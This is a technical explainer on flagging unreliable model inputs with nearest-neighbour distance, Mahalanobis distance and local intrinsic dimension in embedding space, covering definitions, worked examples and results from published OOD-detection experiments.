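# Flagging unreliable model inputs with nearest-neighbour distance and local dimension in embedding space

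## What the signals measure and what makes an input unreliable

A machine-learning model returns an answer for every input it can process, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. An image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will call an airplane a cat or a dog, sometimes with high confidence. People who deploy such models therefore look for a second signal that marks inputs whose predictions deserve less trust. Some of these signals are geometric. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, and a monitoring program compares this list with those stored from the training data. The program can flag an input if its list is far from all the stored lists, or if the stored lists near it form an unusual shape.

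An input's embedding is the vector that a model computes for it at a chosen layer. The encoder is the model, or the part of it, that produces this vector. In a classifier, the chosen layer is usually the penultimate one, just before the network converts the vector into class scores. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a small image-recognition network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes. After training, they ran the encoder once over the training images and stored the embeddings, each a vector of 512 numbers. A stored set like this is called the reference set. The k stored embeddings closest to a new input's embedding form its neighbourhood, and the distance to the k-th of them is the kNN distance. Local intrinsic dimension, participation ratio and spectral entropy describe how many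 dimensions the neighbourhood appears to have.

We expect errors where the reference set is sparse because training adjusts a model's parameters to fit the training examples and does not check its answers anywhere else. Many nearby examples constrain the answer in dense regions, but in sparse regions the model extrapolates, and two models that fit the training data equally well may extrapolate differently. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues, 2020) gives chemists the corresponding rule for collecting data, which is that their training data must sufficiently cover the range of materials they want to explore.

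The argument is plausible but has two weaknesses. First, sparseness is a matter of degree. In spaces with very many dimensions, even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images enclose, so a model extrapolates on nearly everything, and often does it well. Second, the distances are measured between embeddings, and an encoder keeps mainly the information that helped with its training task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell trucks from cars. If a dog matches the features that separate trucks from cars, its embedding can land among the trucks, and a distance computed from that embedding cannot recover the difference.

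### Unusual inputs, wrong predictions and changed data

Discussions of reliability often conflate three questions: whether an input is unusual, whether the model's prediction is wrong, and whether the incoming data as a whole has changed.

An unusual input is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same one. Nobody can observe the distribution behind a single photograph, so by convention researchers count the held-out test images of the training collection as ID and some other collection, or an altered copy of the test images, as OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary the line can be. It reports that brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to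 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the mildest step the network still classifies four out of five images correctly, and no fact about the images determines whether they are OOD.

Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the model as well as the input. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope, and a second model trained on the same data will have a different scope. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between an input's "outlier label", which ignores the classifier, and its "failure label", which records whether the classifier got it wrong. The paper points out that a detector tested against the outlier label is scored as correct for accepting a familiar-looking input even when the classifier got that input wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for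 Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to runway detection during landing, with separate monitors for unusual inputs, model failures, and operating conditions the system wasn't designed for.

A shift in the data distribution is a property of a batch of inputs. One strange input is weak evidence of a shift, since every large training distribution has sparse regions, and Li and colleagues note that an outlier from such a region need not indicate one. The distribution can also shift without any single input looking strange. Suppose a hospital's model begins to receive data from twice as many elderly patients as before, each of whom resembles someone in the training data. Every kNN distance may look normal even though the mix of patients has changed, and detecting the change would require comparing the recent inputs as a group with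 the reference set.

### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. We write p(x) for how often each input x occurs and p(y|x) for the probability of each answer y given that input.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a model trained to read handwritten postcodes starts to receive typed ones, where the digits look different but have the same labels. Semantic shift introduces classes that the model has no label for. If a supermarket scale can only identify apples and pears, any label it gives a mango will be wrong.

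Under concept shift, the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world stories, which depends on where the newspaper is. A report on a bus strike in Lyon is local news in Lyon and world news in Toronto. The text is the same in both cities, so a fixed encoder gives it the same embedding, at the same distance from the reference set. No score that depends only on the embedding can detect this change.

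Authors use these terms differently. For instance, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats concept shift as a type of semantic shift. This grouping obscures the fact that a mango can look unusual but a relabelled news story cannot.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and here a higher score means the input is more suspect. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC measures detection of unusual inputs when the positives are out-of-distribution inputs, and prediction of errors when the positives are misclassified inputs. The same score can have very different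 AUROCs on these two tasks.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Li and colleagues tested several scores computed from the classifier's outputs on 14 image models and found an average FPR95 above 60%.

An operator usually wants to know how many mistakes will remain among the answers that the system lets through, which the risk-coverage curve shows. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system accepts and selective risk, for a classifier, as the error rate among them. The curve plots this error rate against coverage as the system accepts inputs in order from least to most suspicious. At full coverage, the error rate equals the model's ordinary error rate. As coverage shrinks, the curve falls if the score helps find errors and stays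 roughly flat if the score is unrelated to them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the curve as the main measure for detecting failures. One can also fix the tolerable error rate and find the corresponding coverage, as *SIEVES* (2026) does for models that answer questions about images, at error rates from 1% to 30%.

The curve also reflects the accuracy of the underlying model, as *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes. A more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its score is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Comparisons between scores are therefore most reliable when the model stays the same.

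### A perfect detector that misses most errors

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar. It misclassifies 45 of the familiar inputs and 30 of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

As the method assumes, the model in this example makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs (30%) than on familiar ones (5%). A detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0 for OOD detection. Of the 100 inputs it flags, 70 are correct predictions and 30 are errors, so it misses 45 of the 75 errors in total. As a predictor of errors, the same detector has an AUROC of about 0.66.

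Rejecting the 100 flagged inputs still lowers the error rate from 7.5% to 5%, with coverage falling to 90%, whereas rejecting 100 inputs at random would leave the error rate at about 7.5%. But a detector that flagged errors directly could have removed all 75 with the same number of flags.

If the 100 unfamiliar inputs had belonged to new classes, the classifier would have been wrong on every one, and no correct prediction would have been flagged. The 45 errors on familiar inputs would still have been missed. Guérin and colleagues ran this experiment on real image collections, pairing 27 OOD sets with two network designs and using the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. With new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. With altered or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. These shares depend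 on the mix of inputs. When unfamiliar inputs are rarer, a larger share of all errors occurs on familiar inputs, which the detector does not flag.

A score can also do poorly at OOD detection and still tend to rank the inputs with larger errors higher. In tests on models that predict properties of materials, *MOOD* (2026) reports AUROCs for OOD detection near chance on average. Yet every detector in its risk-coverage analysis had a positive median on a scale where 0 means rejecting inputs at random and 1 means rejecting the worst errors first. OOD detection results, good or poor, are therefore no substitute for testing a score against errors.

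### Lack of data and ambiguity

Some of the 45 errors on familiar inputs may have nothing to do with how much data the model saw. A hastily written digit can be halfway between a 4 and a 9, and training on a thousand more such digits would not make it less ambiguous. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the input itself permits more than one answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data can reduce it. The working test for epistemic uncertainty in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) is whether the uncertainty at a point is high when the point is new to the model and falls once the model has trained on it.

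Neighbour distance behaves this way. An input far from the reference set has a large distance, but adding it and a few similar inputs to the set gives the next such input near neighbours. Ambiguity does not increase the distance in the same way. The digit between 4 and 9 may have many close neighbours, some labelled 4 and some 9, in which case its kNN distance will be small.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by adding ambiguous digits to a set of handwritten digits. They measured how densely the training embeddings lay around each input, which is closely related to kNN distance because inputs in dense regions have near neighbours. The densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, but softmax entropy, the spread of the classifier's probabilities over the classes, separated them. When the researchers trained on larger portions of the data, density rose and entropy stayed about the same,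 which is consistent with the definitions. Entropy was unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, however, and could take almost any value on pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen. Li and colleagues found a related confusion in ImageNet, a large photograph collection in which many images show several objects and so have several valid labels. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated these images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

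Nearest-neighbour distance does not use labels, but the neighbours' labels can still be informative about ambiguity. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) presents a method that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from nearest neighbours in embedding space.

The two kinds are harder to separate than the digit example suggests. Ambiguity depends on what the model receives. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doubtful medical diagnosis, which records from more patients may not settle but a blood test or scan of the same patient might. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither kind has an agreed definition, and Jaeger and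 colleagues could not tell the two apart by how the usual estimators of each performed under different shifts.

It is safer to describe kNN distance more narrowly, as a signal that could register a lack of similar examples near an input, with similarity determined by the encoder. An argument by Li and colleagues shows why. Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a classifier's parameters. If a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, this uncertainty shrinks toward zero. But if the encoder separates airplanes from animals, a picture of an airplane remains far from the reference set however many cats and dogs the set contains.

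## Computing the distance to the nearest neighbours

Scoring a point by its distance to its neighbours is an old technique. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) credits it to a 2000 paper by Ramaswamy and co-authors. Sun and colleagues applied it to the embeddings of trained image classifiers in 2022, and later papers on OOD detection routinely use their version as a baseline. It works with an already trained network and leaves it unchanged.

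The preparation happens once:

1. Run the encoder over the training inputs and keep the penultimate-layer vector of each.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1, and store the results as the reference set.

The remaining steps repeat for each new input:

3. Compute the input's vector with the same encoder and scale it to length 1.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from this vector to every stored vector, and sort the distances.
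5. Take the k-th smallest distance as the score, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

If the sorted distances begin 0.21, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.58, the kNN distance for k = 3 is 0.40. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which requires no out-of-distribution examples.

### Why the vectors need scaling

Two vectors can be far apart because they point in different directions or because one is longer than the other. Suppose a stored vector has length 10. An ID input has a vector of length 10 at 70 degrees to the stored one, and an OOD input has a vector of length 1 at 90 degrees. The OOD vector is closer, at a distance of √(10² + 1²) = 10.05 against 11.5 for the ID vector, even though its direction is less similar. A vector of length 1 is never more than 11 away from a vector of length 10. After scaling all three vectors to length 1, the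 ID distance is 1.15 and the OOD distance is 1.41, so the OOD vector is now farther away.

The distance between two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so ranking neighbours by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also uses this equivalence.

The example resembles what Sun and colleagues found in their network, where ID images had longer vectors than OOD images. On ImageNet, scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to about 38%, so without scaling the detector must have accepted nearly every OOD image.

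*T2FNorm* (2023) offers an explanation for the short vectors. In many networks, each number in the penultimate layer is zero or positive and grows when the network finds a feature it learned from the training data. An unfamiliar image activates fewer of these features and so gets a shorter vector. However, the paper argues against scaling the vectors for scoring, and its method scales them only during training. If length separates ID from OOD inputs, scaling before scoring discards useful information and makes OOD vectors look more like ID ones.

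The length of an embedding vector is more useful in some networks than in others. Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that the pattern of short OOD vectors comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time and does not hold in general. For a kNN distance, scaling vectors to unit length is the safer default, because unscaled distances mix direction with a length whose meaning varies between models.

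### Distance, density and dimension

The kNN distance is also a rough measure of how densely the reference points are packed around an input. The local dimension m is the number of directions in which the data spread out near that input. It can be much smaller than the number of coordinates, just as a sheet of paper in a room is two-dimensional although each of its points has three coordinates.

A ball of radius r in m dimensions has volume V_m r^m, where V_m is the volume of the ball with radius 1 (π in two dimensions, 4π/3 in three). If the density ρ of the data is roughly constant inside the ball, the ball contains a share ρ V_m r^m of the distribution. Of n reference points, we then expect about n ρ V_m r^m to fall inside. The kNN distance d_k is the radius at which this count reaches k. Setting the count equal to k and solving for the radius gives

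d_k ≈ (k / (n ρ V_m))^(1/m)

The distance grows as the density falls, but the exponent weakens this effect in high dimensions. Halving the density lengthens the distance by 41% when m = 2 and by 7% when m = 10. A 41% longer distance therefore corresponds to half the density in two dimensions and one thirty-second of it in ten. The same percentage increase in distance implies the same percentage drop in density only when the local dimension is the same, so a score that pools inputs from neighbourhoods of different dimension reflects both density and local dimension.

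The actual count in a ball varies by chance. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, derive the formula with this variation included, for detectors that listen for faulty machines. Taking logarithms, they obtain

log d_k ≈ (1/m) (log k − log(n ρ V_m)) + (1/m) log U

where U is a random factor that doesn't settle to a constant when n grows and k stays fixed. Its relative spread is about 1/√k, so a larger k gives a steadier score. At m = 10, chance alone moves the distance to the single nearest neighbour by about 13%, nearly twice the effect of halving the density. With k = 50 it moves the distance by about 1.4%.

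When k is large, the ball must grow to contain more points, and the density may no longer be constant inside it. If an input belongs to a small group in the training data, for example one with 50 members, its 1,000th neighbour lies outside the group however tightly the group clusters. The input can therefore get a high score even though the training data contains similar examples. In theory, dividing the distance by a local reference distance removes some of the variation in density between groups.

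### Choosing k, the reference set and the encoder

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used validation to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and ImageNet has roughly 1,000, so the chosen k is one hundredth of the class size for CIFAR-10 and about the full class size for ImageNet. These values are not a fixed proportion of class size, so k has to be chosen again for each reference set.

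A small reference set can work almost as well as the full one. Using a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 raised average FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The change is small because the density formula contains k and n only as the ratio k/n, which stays the same when both shrink a hundredfold. Sampling noise increases, but the exponent 1/m dampens it. *MahaVar* (2026) still uses a random 1% subset for its kNN baseline.

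Storage is the main reason to take a subset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and the network in these experiments produced 2,048 numbers for each, which comes to about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A 1% subset needs about 100 megabytes. Speed matters less, since searching the full set with Faiss, a library for fast neighbour search, raised the time per image from about 7 to about 10 milliseconds. Searching the subset added too little time to measure.

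However, the averages can hide a loss on rare groups. A random 1% subset has a 60% chance of containing no member of a group with 50 training images. The ImageNet comparison could not have shown this loss, because with k = 1,000 even the full set was insensitive to such a group. Subsampling is riskier for anyone who chose a small k to recognise rare groups.

Whether to use the k-th distance or the mean of the first k makes little difference. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, place both in one family. If d_1 to d_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the score is

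((d_1^q + … + d_k^q) / k)^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the mean distance, and as q grows it approaches the k-th distance, because the largest term dominates the sum. Gu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the mean and the k-th distance on 23 real datasets. On all six of their additional datasets, which had 30 to 4,970 dimensions, the mean had a higher AUROC by at most 0.034. They used tables of numbers rather than embeddings, and their reference data included the anomalies. Sun and colleagues also found the two distances about equal on ImageNet embeddings, and kept the k-th distance because their theory applies to it.

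The choice of layer is linked to the training loss. A classifier usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the correct class gets a higher probability. Supervised contrastive training instead pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. It applies this loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which reduces the penultimate vector to 128 numbers. Distances in the penultimate layer worked better than distances in the head's output on all four of the OOD collections that Sun and colleagues used with ImageNet, even though the loss applies directly to the head's output. They suggest that the smaller head discards information.

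Results for earlier layers come from related scores. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) reports that cosine similarity separates CIFAR-10 from four OOD collections more clearly in a network's later stages than in its earlier ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that combining earlier layers with the penultimate one improved detection of very different images, up to a point. Earlier layers may therefore be worth adding, but neither result supports replacing the penultimate layer with one of them.

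Contrastive training produced tighter classes and lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 11.1%. The loss may not explain the whole improvement, because the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. An operator who cannot retrain the model should expect results nearer 29.2%.

### Mahalanobis distance

The main alternative in 2022 was the Mahalanobis distance, which summarises each class instead of storing its members. It measures how far an embedding is from the mean of a class relative to how much the class varies in that direction. Suppose the embeddings of a class have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A point 5 units from the mean is ordinary if it lies along the first axis, where that is half a standard deviation, but very unusual along the second, where it is five.

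For an embedding z, the class mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread in every direction, the squared distance is

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The detector computes this distance for every class and uses the smallest value as the score. It needs only one mean per class and a single matrix, which it estimates from the deviations of all training embeddings from their class means.

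The method assumes that each class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Sun and colleagues tested their embeddings statistically and rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject the assumption because of departures too small to matter. Müller and Hein provide better evidence because they relate the size of the departure to how well detection works.

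If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, nearly all its embeddings have almost the same length. In SwinV2-B, a large image transformer, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. The spread of individual classes also deviated strongly from the shared covariance. A second transformer fitted these assumptions much better. It was a less accurate classifier than SwinV2-B (84.5% against 87.1%), but with the Mahalanobis distance its FPR95 on a carefully cleaned OOD collection was 31.3%, compared with 58.2% for SwinV2-B.

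Their remedy is to divide each embedding by its length, as in the kNN procedure, before estimating the means and the covariance. This reduced the Mahalanobis distance's average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet models from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for the kNN distance. On a network with supervised contrastive training, the unscaled Mahalanobis distance was almost useless, with an FPR95 of 95.5%. Scaling reduced this to 44.5%, slightly better than the kNN distance at 47.0%.

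The kNN distance avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it ignores the information in the covariance, such as the directions in which embeddings normally vary a lot. Which matters more depends on the encoder, so storing every embedding is not inherently better than summarising each class.

### The 2022 experiments

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, Sun and colleagues tested five OOD collections: house numbers, textures, indoor and outdoor places, and two further sets of scenes. For the cross-entropy network, the kNN distance had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the five collections, including 9.2% against 28.0% on house numbers, but it was less consistent, with an FPR95 of 83.5% on places, against 47.8% for the kNN distance.

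With contrastive training, FPR95 was 11.1% for the kNN distance and 16.5% for SSD+, which uses the Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings. Both did worse on a harder test with OOD images from CIFAR-100, whose pictures have the same size and style but different subjects. FPR95 rose to 38.8% for the kNN distance and 45.5% for SSD+.

The ImageNet results were less consistent. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for networks of the same design. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the classifier's exponentiated class scores, and a low value marks an input as suspect.

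| Training and score | Plants (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| Cross-entropy, kNN | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive, SSD+ | 57.2 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 36.4 | 63.2 |
| Contrastive, kNN | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |

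Under ordinary training, the kNN distance beats the energy score on average only because of textures. On the other three collections it is worse, with a mean of 69% against 60%. The energy score also has the higher average AUROC, 0.862 against 0.844. A close-up of a woven or cracked surface contains no object that the network learned to recognise, which may be why its embedding is far from the reference set. Scene photographs, by contrast, contain many of the same objects as ImageNet.

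The kNN distance on the contrastive network beats the best competing score, ODIN, by 18 percentage points. ODIN ran on the cross-entropy network, so part of the improvement must come from the training. The paper's main comparison, with SSD+, is fairer because both scores use contrastive embeddings, and the kNN distance leads by 25 points. Müller and Hein list SSD+ among the methods that already scale their embeddings, so scaling probably doesn't explain this gap. The gap is hard to reconcile with the results on their own contrastive network, where the scaled Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the kNN distance, though they used other OOD collections and a different trained network.

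Sun and colleagues also tested a vision transformer trained with cross-entropy. Averaged over the same four collections, FPR95 was 38% for the kNN distance and 63% for the Mahalanobis distance. The kNN distance was not better on every transformer. On one that Müller and Hein tested, its FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 25.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Some images in the OOD test collections contained objects from ImageNet classes, a flaw that nobody had measured in 2022. A field of hay, for instance, counted as OOD although hay is an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD collections and found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 25.6% of those from Textures and 2.5% of those from iNaturalist.

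If a perfect detector accepted such images as often as other ID images, its measured FPR95 on Places would be about 57%, close to the 59.2% of the kNN distance with contrastive training. The Places column is therefore a poor measure of how many truly unfamiliar images the detectors missed. The iNaturalist column is much more reliable, and it shows the same pattern: the kNN distance does slightly worse than the energy score under ordinary training and improves greatly with contrastive training.

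### When is the distance an optimal score?

Sun and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They treat incoming inputs as a mixture in which a fraction ε is OOD. If we knew the densities of both kinds of input, the best rule would be to accept an input whenever its probability of being ID is at least some value β. Because the OOD density is unknown, they assume that OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region where the ID density is below a cutoff and never occur outside it. They then estimate the ID density from the kNN distance and prove that some threshold on the distance gives the same decisions as applying the best rule to the estimated densities.

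The result follows largely from the assumption about where OOD inputs lie. The proof sets the cutoff at exactly the estimated density below which the detector rejects, so the assumption places OOD inputs only where the detector would reject them anyway. The density estimate is also weak at realistic dataset sizes. Scaled vectors with 512 coordinates lie on the surface of a sphere, which has 511 dimensions, and the theorem uses 511 in the exponent instead of the local dimension. The paper's expression for the estimation error includes the term (k/n)^(1/511). For CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and n = 50,000, this term is about 0.99, and no feasible amount of data would make it small. The estimate may be much better if the embeddings occupy far fewer dimensions, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

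*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that low ID density is the score with the highest possible AUROC if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the OOD density divided by the ID density. When OOD inputs are uniform, the numerator is constant, so ranking inputs from highest to lowest ratio is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest ID density.

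But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates. Stretching one region of the space lowers the density there without changing the inputs, and Järve and colleagues show that such a transformation can swap which of two points has the higher density. Each encoder defines its own coordinates, so OOD inputs that are uniform in one embedding space will generally not be uniform in another, and ordinary training does not ensure that they are uniform in any embedding space.

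ID inputs can also be rare near a point of high density. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, whose density is highest at the centre although almost all samples lie about √d from it. With d = 512, the centre is about 23 from a typical sample, while two typical samples are about 32 apart. Scoring inputs by unscaled kNN distance would therefore make the centre look safer than almost any real sample.

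In real embeddings, some OOD inputs do fall in dense regions. Järve and colleagues trained a generative model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 embeddings. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 by this density gave an AUROC of 0.869, so a random CIFAR-100 image had a higher estimated density than a random CIFAR-10 image about 13% of the time. With the datasets' roles swapped, the OOD image had the higher estimated density 27% of the time. Errors in the density estimates may account for some of this overlap.

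Li and colleagues tested embeddings from four ImageNet models without estimating density. They trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD examples, which gave it information that no real detector has, but it still could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these embeddings. That claim is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate more, but a kNN distance uses no OOD examples.

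A smaller experiment resembles their example of the dog among the trucks. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The same overlap would affect a kNN distance computed from these embeddings.

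## Estimating the dimension of a neighbourhood

The kNN distance is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, so it does not depend on how the closer neighbours are spaced. Suppose k = 5 and two inputs both have a kNN distance of 1. The first has its other four neighbours at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the second has them at 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, which leaves an empty region around it. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) distinguishes the two cases. It is also an estimate of m, the local dimension in the density formula.

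Participation ratio and spectral entropy depend on the neighbours' positions relative to each other. In their usual form, they don't use the input's own position.

### The growth of a ball

Since the volume of a ball grows as r^m, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. Anyone who knows two radii and the corresponding volumes can work out the dimension:

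m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID applies this to data by counting points instead of measuring volume. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly chosen data point lies within distance r of the input. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give the definition, which they credit to Houle. Enlarge the radius by a factor 1 + ε, compare the two probabilities, and let ε shrink to zero:

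LID(r) = lim ln(F((1+ε)r) / F(r)) / ln(1+ε) = r F′(r) / F(r)

So if the radius r grows by 1%, the expected number of neighbours grows by about LID(r) per cent. The LID of the input is the limit of LID(r) as r tends to zero.

If the density near the input is constant, F(r) = c r^m, where c includes the density. Then r F′(r) / F(r) = r · c m r^(m−1) / (c r^m) = m. The constant c cancels, so LID depends only on how fast the count grows with r, not on how dense the data are. *Relationships between tail entropies and local intrinsic dimensionality* (Bailey, Houle and Ma, 2023) describes the ideal case as points spread evenly over a smooth surface inside the larger space, where LID equals the dimension of the surface. Real data are less even, and their LID is usually not a whole number.

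### Estimating LID from neighbour distances

A finite reference set has no points closer to the input than its nearest neighbour, so the limit in the definition cannot be computed from it. Estimators instead use the neighbours within r_k, the distance to the k-th neighbour. They model F as a power law inside this radius, F(r)/F(r_k) = (r/r_k)^m, and return the m that makes the observed distances most probable.

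Levina and Bickel derived the estimator in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004) by treating the neighbours as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently at a constant rate per unit of volume. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues derived essentially the same formula in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015) from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually small and large values.

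The derivation is short. Given r_k, each of the k − 1 smaller distances has probability density m r^(m−1) / r_k^m. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood

(k − 1) ln m + (m − 1) Σ ln r_j − (k − 1) m ln r_k

where the sum runs over the k − 1 smaller distances. Its derivative with respect to m is (k − 1)/m − Σ ln(r_k/r_j). Setting this to zero gives

m̂ = (k − 1) / Σ ln(r_k/r_j)

The dimension estimate is the inverse of the average log ratio of the k-th neighbour's distance to each closer neighbour's distance. If most neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is high. This fits the geometry of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

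For the distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the log ratios of the largest distance to each are 0.693, 0.357, 0.223, 0.105 and 0, which sum to 1.378. Dividing by k − 1 = 4 gives a mean of 0.345, and the reciprocal gives a dimension estimate of 2.9. Ma and colleagues include the final zero in the average and so divide by 5, which gives 3.6. Levina and Bickel note that dividing by k − 2 instead would remove the estimator's bias, which gives 2.2.

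All of these conventions are in use. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) divides by k, while *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides by k − 1. The version with k comes from a slightly different problem, in which Amsaleg and colleagues average over all the distances inside a radius chosen in advance, where every distance carries information. Using the k-th distance as the radius makes its own term zero.

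For a fixed k, the choice between k and k − 1 changes every estimate by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. The choice matters when someone copies a threshold from another implementation. The two estimates differ by 25% at k = 5 and by 1% at k = 100.

Doubling every distance leaves the ratios, and therefore the LID estimate, unchanged. An input in a sparse part of the data can thus have the same LID as one in a dense part, even if its kNN distance is twice as large. Conversely, the two inputs at the start of this section have equal kNN distances but LID estimates of 1.1 and 22 (dividing by k).

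If the reference set contains an exact copy of the input, the smallest distance is zero, its log ratio is infinite, and the dimension estimate drops to zero regardless of the other distances. This happens whenever the program scores a training example against a reference set that includes it, so the program must leave that example out.

### A point off the sheet

Suppose the input and its five neighbours lie on a flat sheet, with the distances above. If the input moves 2 units away at right angles to the sheet, each distance r becomes √(r² + 4) by Pythagoras, giving 2.06, 2.12, 2.15, 2.19 and 2.24. The neighbours are the same five points in the same order, and the sheet has not changed. But the distances are now almost equal, so the estimate calculated by dividing by k rises from 3.6 to about 26.

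The estimated dimension is over 550 at 10 units from the sheet. The CIFAR-10 embeddings in Sun and colleagues' experiments have only 512 coordinates, so nothing in that space could have a dimension that high.

Let h be the input's height above an m-dimensional sheet, R the radius of the patch that contains its neighbours, and r a neighbour's distance from the centre of that patch. When h is much larger than R, each log ratio is about (R² − r²)/(2h²). The average of r² over an evenly filled ball is R² m/(m + 2), so the mean log ratio is about R²/((m + 2)h²), and the dimension estimate, its reciprocal, is about (m + 2)(h/R)². Far from the data, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the input's distance from the sheet relative to the neighbourhood's size.

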